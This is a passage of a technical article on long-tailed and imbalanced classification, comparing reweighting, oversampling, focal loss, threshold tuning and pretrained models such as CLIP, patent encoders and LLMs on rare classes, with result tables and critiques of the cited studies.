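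This account of weights holds for a model that can't fit its training data perfectly. If a network can fit it perfectly, its loss is close to zero whatever the weights, and Menon and colleagues note that weighting then has little effect. Weights clearly helped da Cruz Filho and colleagues' small safety classifier, but large networks trained for a long time may need the adjusted loss instead.

Oversampling shows the model rare examples more often. To balance A and E in the worked example, each E item would have to appear 70 times as often as each A item, so the network may memorise it. Undersampling instead discards head examples, and with them information about the head. SMOTE, a popular variant of oversampling, creates new rare examples by interpolating between existing ones. On the 45 tasks, Musayev compared SMOTE with tuning the threshold alone. Both columns give the average change in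 F1 from an untreated model with a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Tuned threshold | SMOTE and tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

For three of the four models, SMOTE did no better than moving the threshold. The neural network gained far more from SMOTE than from moving the threshold, so the decision rule was only part of its problem. Thirty of the 45 tasks are synthetic, and ten of the others come from one set of handwritten digits, so the averages may not carry over to other data. Oversampling also distorts the predicted probabilities. On the fraud data, the best thresholds for gradient boosting and the neural network after SMOTE were about 0.98.

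**Focal loss** ignores class frequency and reduces the loss on examples the model already gets right. It multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class and γ is a setting. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, and one at p = 0.2 keeps 64%. Rare classes have a larger share of hard examples, but Zhu and colleagues note that frequent classes also have many, which limits the effect. *Systematically Optimized CNN-Transformer with Focal Loss for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection on NSL-KDD* (2026) found the best balance at γ = 1.5 for a network intrusion detector. Raising γ to about 3 sharply reduced precision, and adding oversampling made the results worse.

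**Asymmetric loss** adapts focal loss to multi-label tasks, where a label with 1% prevalence has 99 negatives for every positive. It reduces the loss on easy negatives much more than on easy positives, and gives zero loss to negatives whose predicted probability is below a small margin, so rare positives have more influence on training. It probably also causes more false alarms, because the loss barely penalizes slightly raised scores on negatives.

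Kang and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced batches, which leaves the features unchanged. A related correction rescales that layer's class vectors to similar lengths after training. Menon and colleagues found that whether this helps depends on the training algorithm. With Adam, a widely used algorithm, the vectors of frequent classes were not longer than those of rare ones, so rescaling was ineffective.

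Zhu and colleagues tested several of these methods on ImageNet-LT with the same network:

| Training method | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.0% | 38.1% | 8.8% | 44.9% |
| Focal loss | 64.9% | 36.5% | 8.2% | 43.6% |
| Last layer retrained | 61.9% | 45.9% | 27.0% | 49.5% |
| Balanced Softmax | 62.1% | 48.4% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Balanced Softmax, stronger adjustment | 61.1% | 49.2% | 32.9% | 51.6% |

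Focal loss made every group worse. The other three methods lowered the head by four or five points and raised the tail by 18 to 24. Retraining the last layer did about as well as adjusting the scores after training, which suggests that both mainly correct the same bias. The stronger adjustment leads by only half a point, and that lead may be inflated because Zhu and colleagues chose the strength by recall on the test images, at least on Places-LT.

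### A tail gain that shrank on held-out data

Xiang, Yang and Shen (2026), in *AutoTail-BSFGM*, fine-tuned a Chinese language model to sort the titles of scientific papers into 13 categories. Their method combines a mild logit adjustment for the rarer classes, a small amount of Balanced Softmax, and adversarial training, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on a validation set of 1,000 titles and a "lockbox" set of 800, which they didn't use until they had settled on the method. They averaged each result over three training runs.

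| Change in score, in points | Validation | Lockbox |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on tail classes | +6.03 | +2.12 |
| Accuracy on medium classes | −1.58 | −2.16 |
| Accuracy on head classes | +0.54 | +0.23 |
| Overall accuracy | +0.70 | −0.08 |
| Macro-F1 | +1.33 | +0.26 |
| Macro recall | +2.64 | +1.22 |

On the lockbox, the tail gain shrank by two thirds, to 2.12 points, and overall accuracy didn't rise. The lockbox has only 63 tail titles, so this gain is between one and two more correct titles per run. The medium classes lost more correct titles than the tail gained. The improvement in macro recall may be real, but it was only half as large as on the validation set, where accuracy also rose.

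The method did better on a second task, sorting abstracts into 67 disciplines. With the same language model, lockbox accuracy rose from 69.41% to 69.90%. It rose by about one point on both the tail and medium classes and fell by 0.29 points on the head classes. Even on this task, the difference was compatible with chance in a paired test of the lockbox predictions (p = 0.275).

### Tuning for macro-F1 or micro-F1

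The half-of-F1 rule also applies to micro-F1, which pools counts across labels. Each positive prediction adds 1 to the same denominator, whatever its label, so with calibrated probabilities all labels should share one threshold, equal to half of the best micro-F1. Macro-F1 needs a separate threshold for each label.

Suppose a common label can reach an F1 of 0.80, a rare one 0.30, and the two together a micro-F1 of 0.76. Tuning for macro-F1 gives thresholds of 0.40 and 0.15, while tuning for micro-F1 gives 0.38 for both. An item with a probability of 0.25 for the rare label gets that label only under macro tuning. Lipton and colleagues point out that if the model has no information about a rare label, macro tuning assigns the label to every item, while micro tuning assigns it to none.

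Either policy is risky without checking individual labels. Micro tuning can stop a model from predicting rare labels that it recognises fairly well, and it did not reveal the "earn" collapse in Kumar's experiments. Macro tuning can make a model predict many labels that it can't recognise. *DRAGON* (2026), which labels software repositories by topic, tries a compromise. It chooses a threshold for each class by maximising micro-F1 plus a class-coverage bonus that rewards the use of more labels. The size of the bonus is another setting to choose.

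Developers face the same choice when they pick one of several trained models or decide when to stop training. Selecting by validation macro-F1 favours models that handle rare classes well, but a few validation items can determine which model is chosen.

Lower thresholds usually reduce accuracy on individual yes-or-no decisions. In *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification Performance* (2025), threshold tuning reduced this accuracy from about 96.6% to 94.6%, so the number of wrong decisions rose by more than half.

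Thresholds can also vary by document. *RAPT* (Jayawardena, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2026) finds the ten labelled documents most similar to a new one and uses the model's errors on them to correct the new document's scores. It then sets the threshold using either the number of correct labels on those ten documents or the scores of those labels. The paper reports higher scores than with fixed thresholds, whether shared or set for each label, on an industrial collection and six public ones. However, it kept only the 100 most frequent labels of each data set (50 for hospital notes), so the results give little evidence about the tail.

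### Thresholds fitted to a handful of examples

When each label has its own threshold, each threshold must be estimated separately, and rare labels have little data for this. Lipton and colleagues describe the result as a winner's curse, in which the threshold that looks best on the validation data does so partly by luck.

If a model's scores for a label are random and ten of 1,000 validation items are positive, always predicting the label gives an F1 of 0.0198. But there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the ten positives is among the five highest scores. A threshold that accepts only those five then has an F1 of at least 2/15, or 0.13, so tuning will choose it over always predicting the label. On new data, that threshold's expected F1 is below 0.01. With several hundred rare labels, some such accidents are almost certain, and each one raises the validation macro-F1. In simulations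 by Lipton and colleagues with very rare labels, tuning on a million examples still produced thresholds that were far too strict.

Musayev's results fit this pattern. Tuning raised F1 by an average of 0.120 when there were between 15 and 40 negatives for each positive, but by only 0.045 when there were more than 100, where the validation data probably held too few positives for a stable choice. Overfitting the thresholds did not inflate these gains, because Musayev chose each threshold on one part of the data and measured F1 on another.

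One precaution is to give rare labels a threshold chosen across all labels. *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (2026) first finds the single threshold between 0.20 and 0.80 that gives the best validation macro-F1, then sets thresholds for individual labels. A cautious version would keep the shared threshold for any label with only a few validation examples. For a label with a best F1 of 0.20, the shared threshold would be well above the ideal of 0.10. The label would lose some correct predictions, but its validation score would depend much less on chance.

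## What pretrained models do for rare classes

Rebalanced training and better thresholds can only use what a model has already learned, and a network can't learn much about a class from five photographs. Pretraining adds information from other data. Developers first train a model on a large general collection, such as web text or captioned pictures, and then adapt it to their task. Full fine-tuning continues training all the model's parameters on the task's data. Lightweight fine-tuning trains a small part of them and freezes the rest.

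### What pretraining adds, and its own long tail

A pretrained model arrives with features that already separate many kinds of objects or topics, so the few examples of a rare class don't have to create them. It may also have learned what the name of the class means. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses both kinds of knowledge. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on web images and their captions so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. CLIP can sort photographs into classes without any training on the task, which researchers call zero-shot classification:

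1. Write a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat".
2. Turn each sentence into a vector with the text encoder.
3. Turn the photograph into a vector with the image encoder.
4. Choose the class whose vector has the largest cosine with the photograph's vector.

These steps don't use the number of training examples per class, so the skew of the task's own data can't bias the result.

However, the pretraining data is also long-tailed. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on what language models fail to learn from web text, where a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. A fact's average effect on the model's parameters is proportional to its frequency, and the same arithmetic favours class A in the worked example. The model can also often lower its loss by predicting a common, generic continuation instead of the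 rare correct one. In one study the survey cites, open-source models missed about 60% of the rare diseases in a set of patients, even though the prompt described the relevant signs. Other cited work suggests that larger models lose fewer rare facts.

A class can therefore be rare in the task's data and common in the pretraining data. The tail of ImageNet-LT is rare only because Liu and colleagues discarded most of its images, and the web probably has many pictures of the same objects. Shi and colleagues found a clear example in a skewed version of CIFAR-100. Their method reached 80.3% accuracy when it started from CLIP and 89.1% when it started from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs. They warn that several ImageNet-21K classes match classes in CIFAR-100, so the second network had probably seen many labelled examples of the supposedly rare classes.

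### CLIP on long-tailed photographs

Shi and colleagues compared several ways of adapting CLIP to ImageNet-LT and Places-LT. The table gives each method's accuracy on class-balanced test sets, where accuracy equals macro recall and mostly hides false alarms for rare classes. All the results use test-time ensembling, which averages the model's predictions over several crops of each image.

| Method | ImageNet-LT head | Tail | All | Places-LT head | Tail | All |
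|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.2% | 67.7% | 68.3% | 38.3% | 45.9% | 40.2% |
| New classifier, CLIP frozen | 77.6% | 68.0% | 74.4% | 49.1% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.2% | 53.8% | 74.4% | 51.6% | 36.2% | 47.2% |
| Small random share of parameters | 80.9% | 72.2% | 77.8% | 51.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% |
| Small added modules | 81.3% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 51.7% | 50.9% | 52.2% |

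Zero-shot CLIP had almost the same accuracy on head and tail classes in ImageNet-LT, and it was more accurate on tail classes in Places-LT. Its tail accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 67.7%, compared with 38.2% for a network that Terven and colleagues trained from scratch with Balanced Softmax.

Training on the task then reopened the gap between head and tail accuracy. A new classifier on top of the frozen CLIP features raised head accuracy on ImageNet-LT by 8.4 points and tail accuracy by 0.3. On Places-LT the gains were 10.8 and 2.3 points. Full fine-tuning raised head accuracy further but lowered tail accuracy by 14.2 points on ImageNet-LT and 12.0 on Places-LT, compared with training only the classifier. This happened even though Shi and colleagues trained with logit adjustment and initialized the classifier from the class names.

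Without test-time ensembling, full fine-tuning scored slightly lower overall than classifier-only training, with 72.9% against 73.5% on ImageNet-LT and 46.4% against 48.5% on Places-LT. After Shi and colleagues corrected some mistakes in their code and reran everything for *LIFT+*, the 2025 extension of this work, the figures were 71.6% against 73.6% on ImageNet-LT and 46.6% against 48.4% on Places-LT. The overall difference is small, and with ensembling the two methods tie at 74.4% on ImageNet-LT, despite the 14-point difference on the tail.

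### Why full fine-tuning hurts the tail

To find the cause, Shi and colleagues compared the average image features of different classes with each other, and each image's features with the average for its own class, separately for training and test images.

Training only the classifier left the averages of different classes fairly similar, which limited accuracy on the head. Full fine-tuning put the class averages almost at right angles to each other, which helps separate the classes. But in the tail classes, test images no longer lay at the same distances from their class average as training images did, because the network had memorised the few tail images it was trained on.

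Logit adjustment can't correct this. Write x for the features of an image and ζ for the ratio P(x | class, in training) / P(x | class, in testing). If all classes are equally common in testing, Bayes' rule gives

P(class | x, in training) ∝ P(class | x, in testing) × prevalence in training × ζ

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The adjusted loss accounts for the prevalence and assumes that ζ is 1. Suppose the training images of a tail class cluster in one place, and a new image of the class lands somewhere that the training features make ten times less likely than it really is. Then ζ is 0.1, the model's odds for the correct class are ten times too low, and the score of that class is too low by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Correcting the score would require knowing ζ, and five images are too few to estimate it.

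Shi and colleagues therefore tried to prevent the distortion. They trained a random share of the entries in each of CLIP's weight matrices and froze the rest. Training between 0.1% and 2% of the parameters worked best. Accuracy fell when they trained more, even after they searched for the best learning rate. The partly frozen network separated the classes about as well as a fully fine-tuned one, but kept training and test images of the tail classes at similar distances from their class averages. A likely reason is that a network with so few trainable parameters can only make changes that help many classes at once, not special adjustments for five images.

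Adding small trainable modules worked slightly better than training a random selection of parameters. The best design, AdaptFormer, adds a side path to each layer that compresses the features, applies a simple non-linear function and expands them again. On ImageNet-LT, its modules have 0.62 million trainable parameters, compared with 85.8 million in an image encoder of the same architecture. The random selection came within half a point of AdaptFormer, so the number of trained parameters seems to matter more than their position. But one of the six designs, which trains only a few extra input vectors, scored 66.8% on the ImageNet-LT tail, slightly below training only the classifier.

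Peng, Zhang and Cheung (2025), in *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition*, feed a description of each class into the image encoder during fine-tuning, so that the network attends to the relevant parts of the picture. This helped head classes more than tail classes. They attribute this to the same mismatch between training and test features, and add a loss term to compensate for it.

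### How much the pretrained features do alone

Shi and colleagues also built up their method one step at a time on ImageNet-LT, starting with a new classifier trained on frozen CLIP features with ordinary cross-entropy loss.

| Steps included | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier, ordinary loss | 82.6% | 56.7% | 13.8% | 60.9% |
| + lightweight fine-tuning | 84.7% | 66.3% | 33.7% | 68.9% |
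| + logit adjustment | 79.7% | 74.7% | 61.7% | 74.9% |
| + classifier started from class names | 80.2% | 76.1% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| + test-time ensembling | 81.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 78.3% |

In the first row, pretraining raises only head accuracy. Tail accuracy is 13.8%, lower than the 22.4% that Terven and colleagues got from ordinary training without pretraining, while head accuracy is about 14 points higher. The comparison is rough because the networks differ. Zero-shot CLIP, with the same features as the first row's model, reached 67.7% on the tail. Ordinary training on skewed labels replaced CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which recognizes rare classes from their names, with one that had to learn them from a few images each.

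Starting the classifier from class names helps the tail far more than the head. In the complete method, starting from the text vectors of the class names instead of random values raised the tail from 63.2% to 73.4% and the head from 80.8% to 81.3%. Starting from the average features of each class's training images reached only 69.4% on the tail, presumably because an average of five images is unreliable. On Places-LT, class names raised the tail from 41.0% to 50.9% and the head by half a point.

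### Images unlike the pretraining data

The web has more pictures of dogs and kitchens than of obscure beetles. On iNaturalist 2018, zero-shot CLIP could tell kingdoms and phyla apart but did poorly on species. After lightweight fine-tuning, it reached 79.1% overall accuracy without ensembling, against 76.1% for LiVT, a network of the same design trained from scratch. The fine-tuned CLIP scored 6.3 points higher than LiVT on tail classes and 6.5 points lower on head classes.

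Chen and Su (2026) report in *SciLT* that the relative gain from CLIP and lightweight fine-tuning is 26% on ImageNet-LT, 25% on Places-LT and only 4% on iNaturalist. They attribute the weak result on iNaturalist's head classes to the fine distinctions between species. Logit adjustment also lowers head accuracy on its own, so it may account for part of the loss. The choice of pretraining data matters too. In Shi and colleagues' reruns, a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K beat CLIP on iNaturalist (81.1% to 79.2%) but lost to it on Places-LT (48.1% to 51.5%).

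Chen and Su then tested images even less like everyday photographs, including microscope images of white blood cells, pictures of skin lesions and chest X-rays. They compared CLIP, fitted with AdaptFormer modules, to ResNet-18, a small network trained from scratch. The test sets keep their natural class imbalance, so accuracy and macro recall differ.

| Data set and loss | Accuracy, from scratch | Accuracy, CLIP | Macro recall, from scratch | Macro recall, CLIP |
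|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, ordinary | 95.1% | 98.2% | 94.7% | 97.3% |
| Blood cells, logit-adjusted | 93.8% | 97.6% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Skin lesions, ordinary | 75.3% | 79.9% | 58.1% | 62.2% |
| Skin lesions, logit-adjusted | 66.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% | 72.4% |
| Chest X-rays, ordinary | 41.0% | 39.7% | 13.6% | 11.1% |
| Chest X-rays, logit-adjusted | 22.2% | 19.7% | 24.6% | 20.8% |

With logit adjustment, CLIP raised macro recall on skin lesions by 6.5 points and cut the average class error on blood cells from 4.2% to 1.8%. Chen and Su call the gains marginal, which understates the results on these two data sets. On chest X-rays, however, CLIP was worse than the small network on both scores and with both losses. With ordinary loss, the fine-tuned CLIP recognised 31.9% of the images in the most frequent group of findings, 1.3% in the middle group and none in the rarest.

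The comparison does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of using a different, larger network, and Chen and Su plan to repeat it over several training runs. They also found that, with logit adjustment, the second-to-last layer of the fine-tuned network had a recall of 14.2% on the rarest chest findings, against 11.3% for the last layer. The last layer may be too specialised for the kind of images CLIP was trained on. Their method combines the two layers and gives the best harmonic mean of accuracy and macro recall on the X-rays, but its macro recall of 18.8% is below the 24.6% of the small network trained from scratch with logit adjustment.

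### Patents: a specialised encoder against a general language model

Language models can use the definition of a rare label. *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification* (Emer, Lippi and colleagues, 2026) compares five general language models with four smaller BERT-type models, or encoders, trained on the task.

Emer and colleagues trained models to assign each American patent to one or more subclasses of the Cooperative Patent Classification, such as G06F for digital data processing, using only its title and abstract. They used 50,250 patents from 2006 to 2017 for training, 10,000 from 2018 to choose settings and 10,000 from 2019 for testing. G06F has 6,272 training patents, while the rarest subclass, for certain cellar tools, has four.

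Emer and colleagues first gave the encoders ordinary full fine-tuning and prompted the language models without training them on the task. The few-shot prompt contained two fixed examples and the two training patents most similar to the patent being classified. The team then adapted the best model of each type. They retrained BERT-for-Patents, an encoder pretrained on patent text, with asymmetric loss and oversampling, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a general model with 9 billion parameters, with LoRA. LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each.

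| System | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.401 | 0.044 |
| BERT-for-Patents | 0.592 | 0.208 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, zero-shot | 0.455 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, few-shot | 0.525 | 0.320 |
| BERT-for-Patents, asymmetric loss and oversampling | 0.616 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 0.602 | 0.379 |

Pretraining on patents raised BERT's macro-F1 almost fivefold and its micro-F1 by less than half, so it helped rare subclasses in particular. Before adaptation, Qwen with a few examples scored clearly lower than BERT-for-Patents on micro-F1 but clearly higher on macro-F1. After adaptation, BERT-for-Patents led on both, which suggests that much of its weakness on rare subclasses came from how it was trained. It also used far less energy per patent.

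The size of the improvement from retraining is uncertain for two reasons. Emer and colleagues chose the encoders' decision threshold to maximise micro-F1, so a threshold chosen for macro-F1 might have recovered part of the gain without retraining. The improvement was also much smaller on the 2018 patents, where retraining raised macro-F1 from 0.478 to 0.543, than on the 2019 patents, where it raised macro-F1 from 0.208 to 0.410, although micro-F1 was similar in both years. Averaging over a longer list of subclasses in 2019, some of them absent, would not explain this difference, because it would have lowered both scores by the same factor. From 2018 to 2019, macro-F1 fell by 56% without retraining and by 24% with it.

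Prompts affected macro-F1 more than micro-F1. On a sample of the 2018 patents, telling Qwen that missing a subclass is worse than adding a doubtful one raised zero-shot macro-F1 from 0.037 to 0.164, but micro-F1 only from 0.285 to 0.310. The instruction works much like lowering the decision threshold.

Emer and colleagues also gave the models the definitions of the 20 subclasses closest to the patent's text and limited their answers to those. For Mistral-7B, one of the weaker language models, macro-F1 rose from 0.044 to 0.135 while micro-F1 fell from 0.203 to 0.175. The same limit cut macro-F1 from 0.208 to 0.095 for BERT-for-Patents, which doesn't read the definitions. The shortlist must often have left out correct subclasses, but the definitions raised Mistral-7B's macro-F1 by more than the missing subclasses lowered it.

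Emer and colleagues combined the two approaches by giving the fine-tuned Qwen the 5% of patents about which the encoder was least certain. Micro-F1 on those 500 patents rose from 0.298 to 0.378, but macro-F1 over the whole test set rose only from 0.410 to 0.412. When they gave Qwen 20% of the patents, the gain on those patents almost disappeared.

### Broad categories stay hard

The models remained weak on Section Y of the patent classification after pretraining and rebalancing. This section covers subjects that cut across the others, such as technologies for limiting climate change. The adapted encoder's micro-F1 was 0.443 there, against 0.616 overall, and the fine-tuned Qwen's was 0.393. Rarity doesn't explain this weakness, because Section Y includes the third most frequent subclass in the training data, with 4,290 patents.

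Emer and colleagues measured a subclass's breadth as the average distance between each patent's vector and the centre of the subclass's other patents. They fitted a regression that predicts a subclass's F1 from its breadth, the logarithms of its training and test counts, and its section. For the encoder, a 0.01 increase in breadth was associated with a drop of about 0.06 in F1. A tenfold increase in training patents was associated with a gain of about 0.20, if the logarithms are natural. The link with breadth was statistically much stronger than the link with training count. Subclasses in Section Y scored about 0.35 lower than their breadth and counts would predict.

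This regression can't prove that breadth causes the errors, and it accounts for only about a third of the variation in F1. But its result fits those from the safety classifiers, where every model did poorly on a loosely defined category.

These errors matter to people who count patents by technology. Emer and colleagues added up the absolute differences between each model's subclass counts and the true counts, then divided by the total number of true labels. The encoder's error was 22% overall and 53% within Section Y, while Qwen's was 28% and 72%. Qwen also had lower micro-F1 and macro-F1, but it ranked countries within each technology slightly better, with an average error of 1.34 places compared with 1.43 for the encoder. On 10,000 European patent applications, the adapted encoder again outperformed the fine-tuned Qwen.

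### Event detection: lightweight fine-tuning helps some models

Lightweight fine-tuning had a less consistent effect on text than on photographs. In *Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA for Improved Performance*, Al Monsur, Bommisetty and Kim (2026) trained models to find the words in a sentence that express an event and to name its type. Their main data set, MAVEN, has 118,732 events of 168 types from Wikipedia. The table compares scores for full fine-tuning and LoRA on a scale of 0 to 100.

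| Model | Micro-F1, full | Micro-F1, LoRA | Macro-F1, full | Macro-F1, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 64.37 | 67.79 | 57.23 | 59.31 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 65.89 | 68.11 | 57.21 | 59.37 |
| RoBERTa-base | 68.93 | 68.83 | 61.41 | 61.50 |
| BERT-large | 67.48 | 67.52 | 59.99 | 57.45 |
| T5-large | 66.10 | 61.93 | 57.30 | 51.03 |

Al Monsur and colleagues conclude that LoRA helps with rare event types. It did for Llama and Qwen, but of the ten models they trained with and without LoRA, three had lower macro-F1 with it, and T5-large lost more than six points. Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so they label each word without using the words after it. Adding information about the whole sentence to each word raised the best macro-F1 to 62.07, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model that processes text in both directions, came within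 a point of that with full fine-tuning. All these results come from one split of the data, so differences of a point or two may not be real.

Their comparison of prompting with fine-tuning uses the name macro-F1 for two different scores. Llama with 8 billion parameters, given labelled examples in its prompt, had a reported macro-F1 of 54.13. That is almost exactly the harmonic mean of its macro precision (56.82) and macro recall (51.72), and the same holds for the other models given examples. These scores are therefore F1 of averages, while those of the fine-tuned models are ordinary macro-F1. The best fine-tuned model scores about 63.3 on F1 of averages, so fine-tuning leads prompting by roughly nine points, not the eight that the reported scores give.

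The smaller data set, RAMS, also has a suspicious number. The fully fine-tuned Llama's macro-F1 (33.19) is higher than both its macro precision (32.20) and its macro recall (27.89), which Opitz and Burst proved is impossible if all three scores cover the same classes. This macro-F1 is probably a mistake, and it is the only one in the paper on which full fine-tuning of Llama beat LoRA with sentence information. Prompting also did about as well as fine-tuning on RAMS, which Al Monsur and colleagues attribute to the small amount of training data.

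### Generated medical codes

A language model can also write out the labels itself. *Beyond ICD Codes* fine-tunes four language models to read a hospital note and generate its diagnosis codes. Averaged over five training runs, their micro-F1 scores look respectable but their macro-F1 scores do not. Scores are again on a scale of 0 to 100. MIMIC-III has 8,929 codes and MIMIC-IV has 16,155.

| Model and output | MIMIC-III micro-F1 | MIMIC-III macro-F1 | MIMIC-IV micro-F1 | MIMIC-IV macro-F1 |
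|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion, codes | 50.15 | 5.64 | 53.40 | 6.29 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion, semantic IDs | 53.65 | 7.14 | 56.35 | 8.10 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, codes | 55.41 | 10.12 | 58.17 | 10.96 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, semantic IDs | 57.69 | 11.50 | 59.51 | 12.17 |

Part of the low macro-F1 may come from codes with no test documents, if the average includes them. But a language model also has a particular difficulty with codes. It may know a good deal about acute heart failure, but the string "I50.21" gives it little to connect that knowledge to. The paper replaces each code with a semantic ID, a short sequence of new symbols, in four steps:

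1. Write a profile of each code with its description, its synonyms and its place in the classification.
2. Turn the profiles into vectors and sort them into groups, then into subgroups and sub-subgroups.
3. Use the path through the groups as the ID, with an extra symbol if two codes share a path.
4. Train the model to translate between profiles and IDs as well as to code the notes.

With semantic IDs, acute systolic and acute diastolic heart failure share their first two symbols and differ in the third. A rare code can benefit from the training examples of related codes, because the model learns the shared symbols from all of them. Across the four models and two data sets, semantic IDs raised macro-F1 by 1.2 to 3.2 points and micro-F1 by 1.3 to 8.0 points. The relative gains in macro-F1 are larger, but they start from a very low level. Using a model nearly seven times as large raised Qwen3's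 macro-F1 by more than semantic IDs did.

### When the gap closes and when only the head gains

Pretraining left the smallest gap between head and tail classes on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, whose rare classes are everyday objects and scenes with plain names. Fine-tuning with small added modules left the tail 7.9 points behind the head on ImageNet-LT and 0.8 points behind on Places-LT. Everyday classes weren't enough by themselves, though, because the same kind of fine-tuning with an ordinary loss and no class names gave 84.7% on the head and 33.7% on the tail.

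Pretraining helps less when the rare classes were also rare in the pretraining data, as chest findings probably were for CLIP, or when the labels are opaque codes. The model then has to learn each rare class from the task's own few examples, and the pretrained features mostly help the classes that have enough examples. Developers can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, as the retrieval pipeline for hydropower licences did with category definitions.

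The largest language model in these patent, event and coding experiments has 12 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models. Yock and colleagues tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a system that beat a specialised model on rare medical codes, but part of that advantage probably came from the official index in which the system looked up the codes.

Scoring a pretrained model by class-frequency group before fine-tuning shows how well it already handles the tail. On ImageNet-LT, the gap between head and tail was 1.5 points before fine-tuning and 28 points after full fine-tuning, so most of the final gap must have come from the training. If the tail is far behind before fine-tuning, definitions, retrieval or more labelled examples are likely to help more than a different way of fine-tuning.
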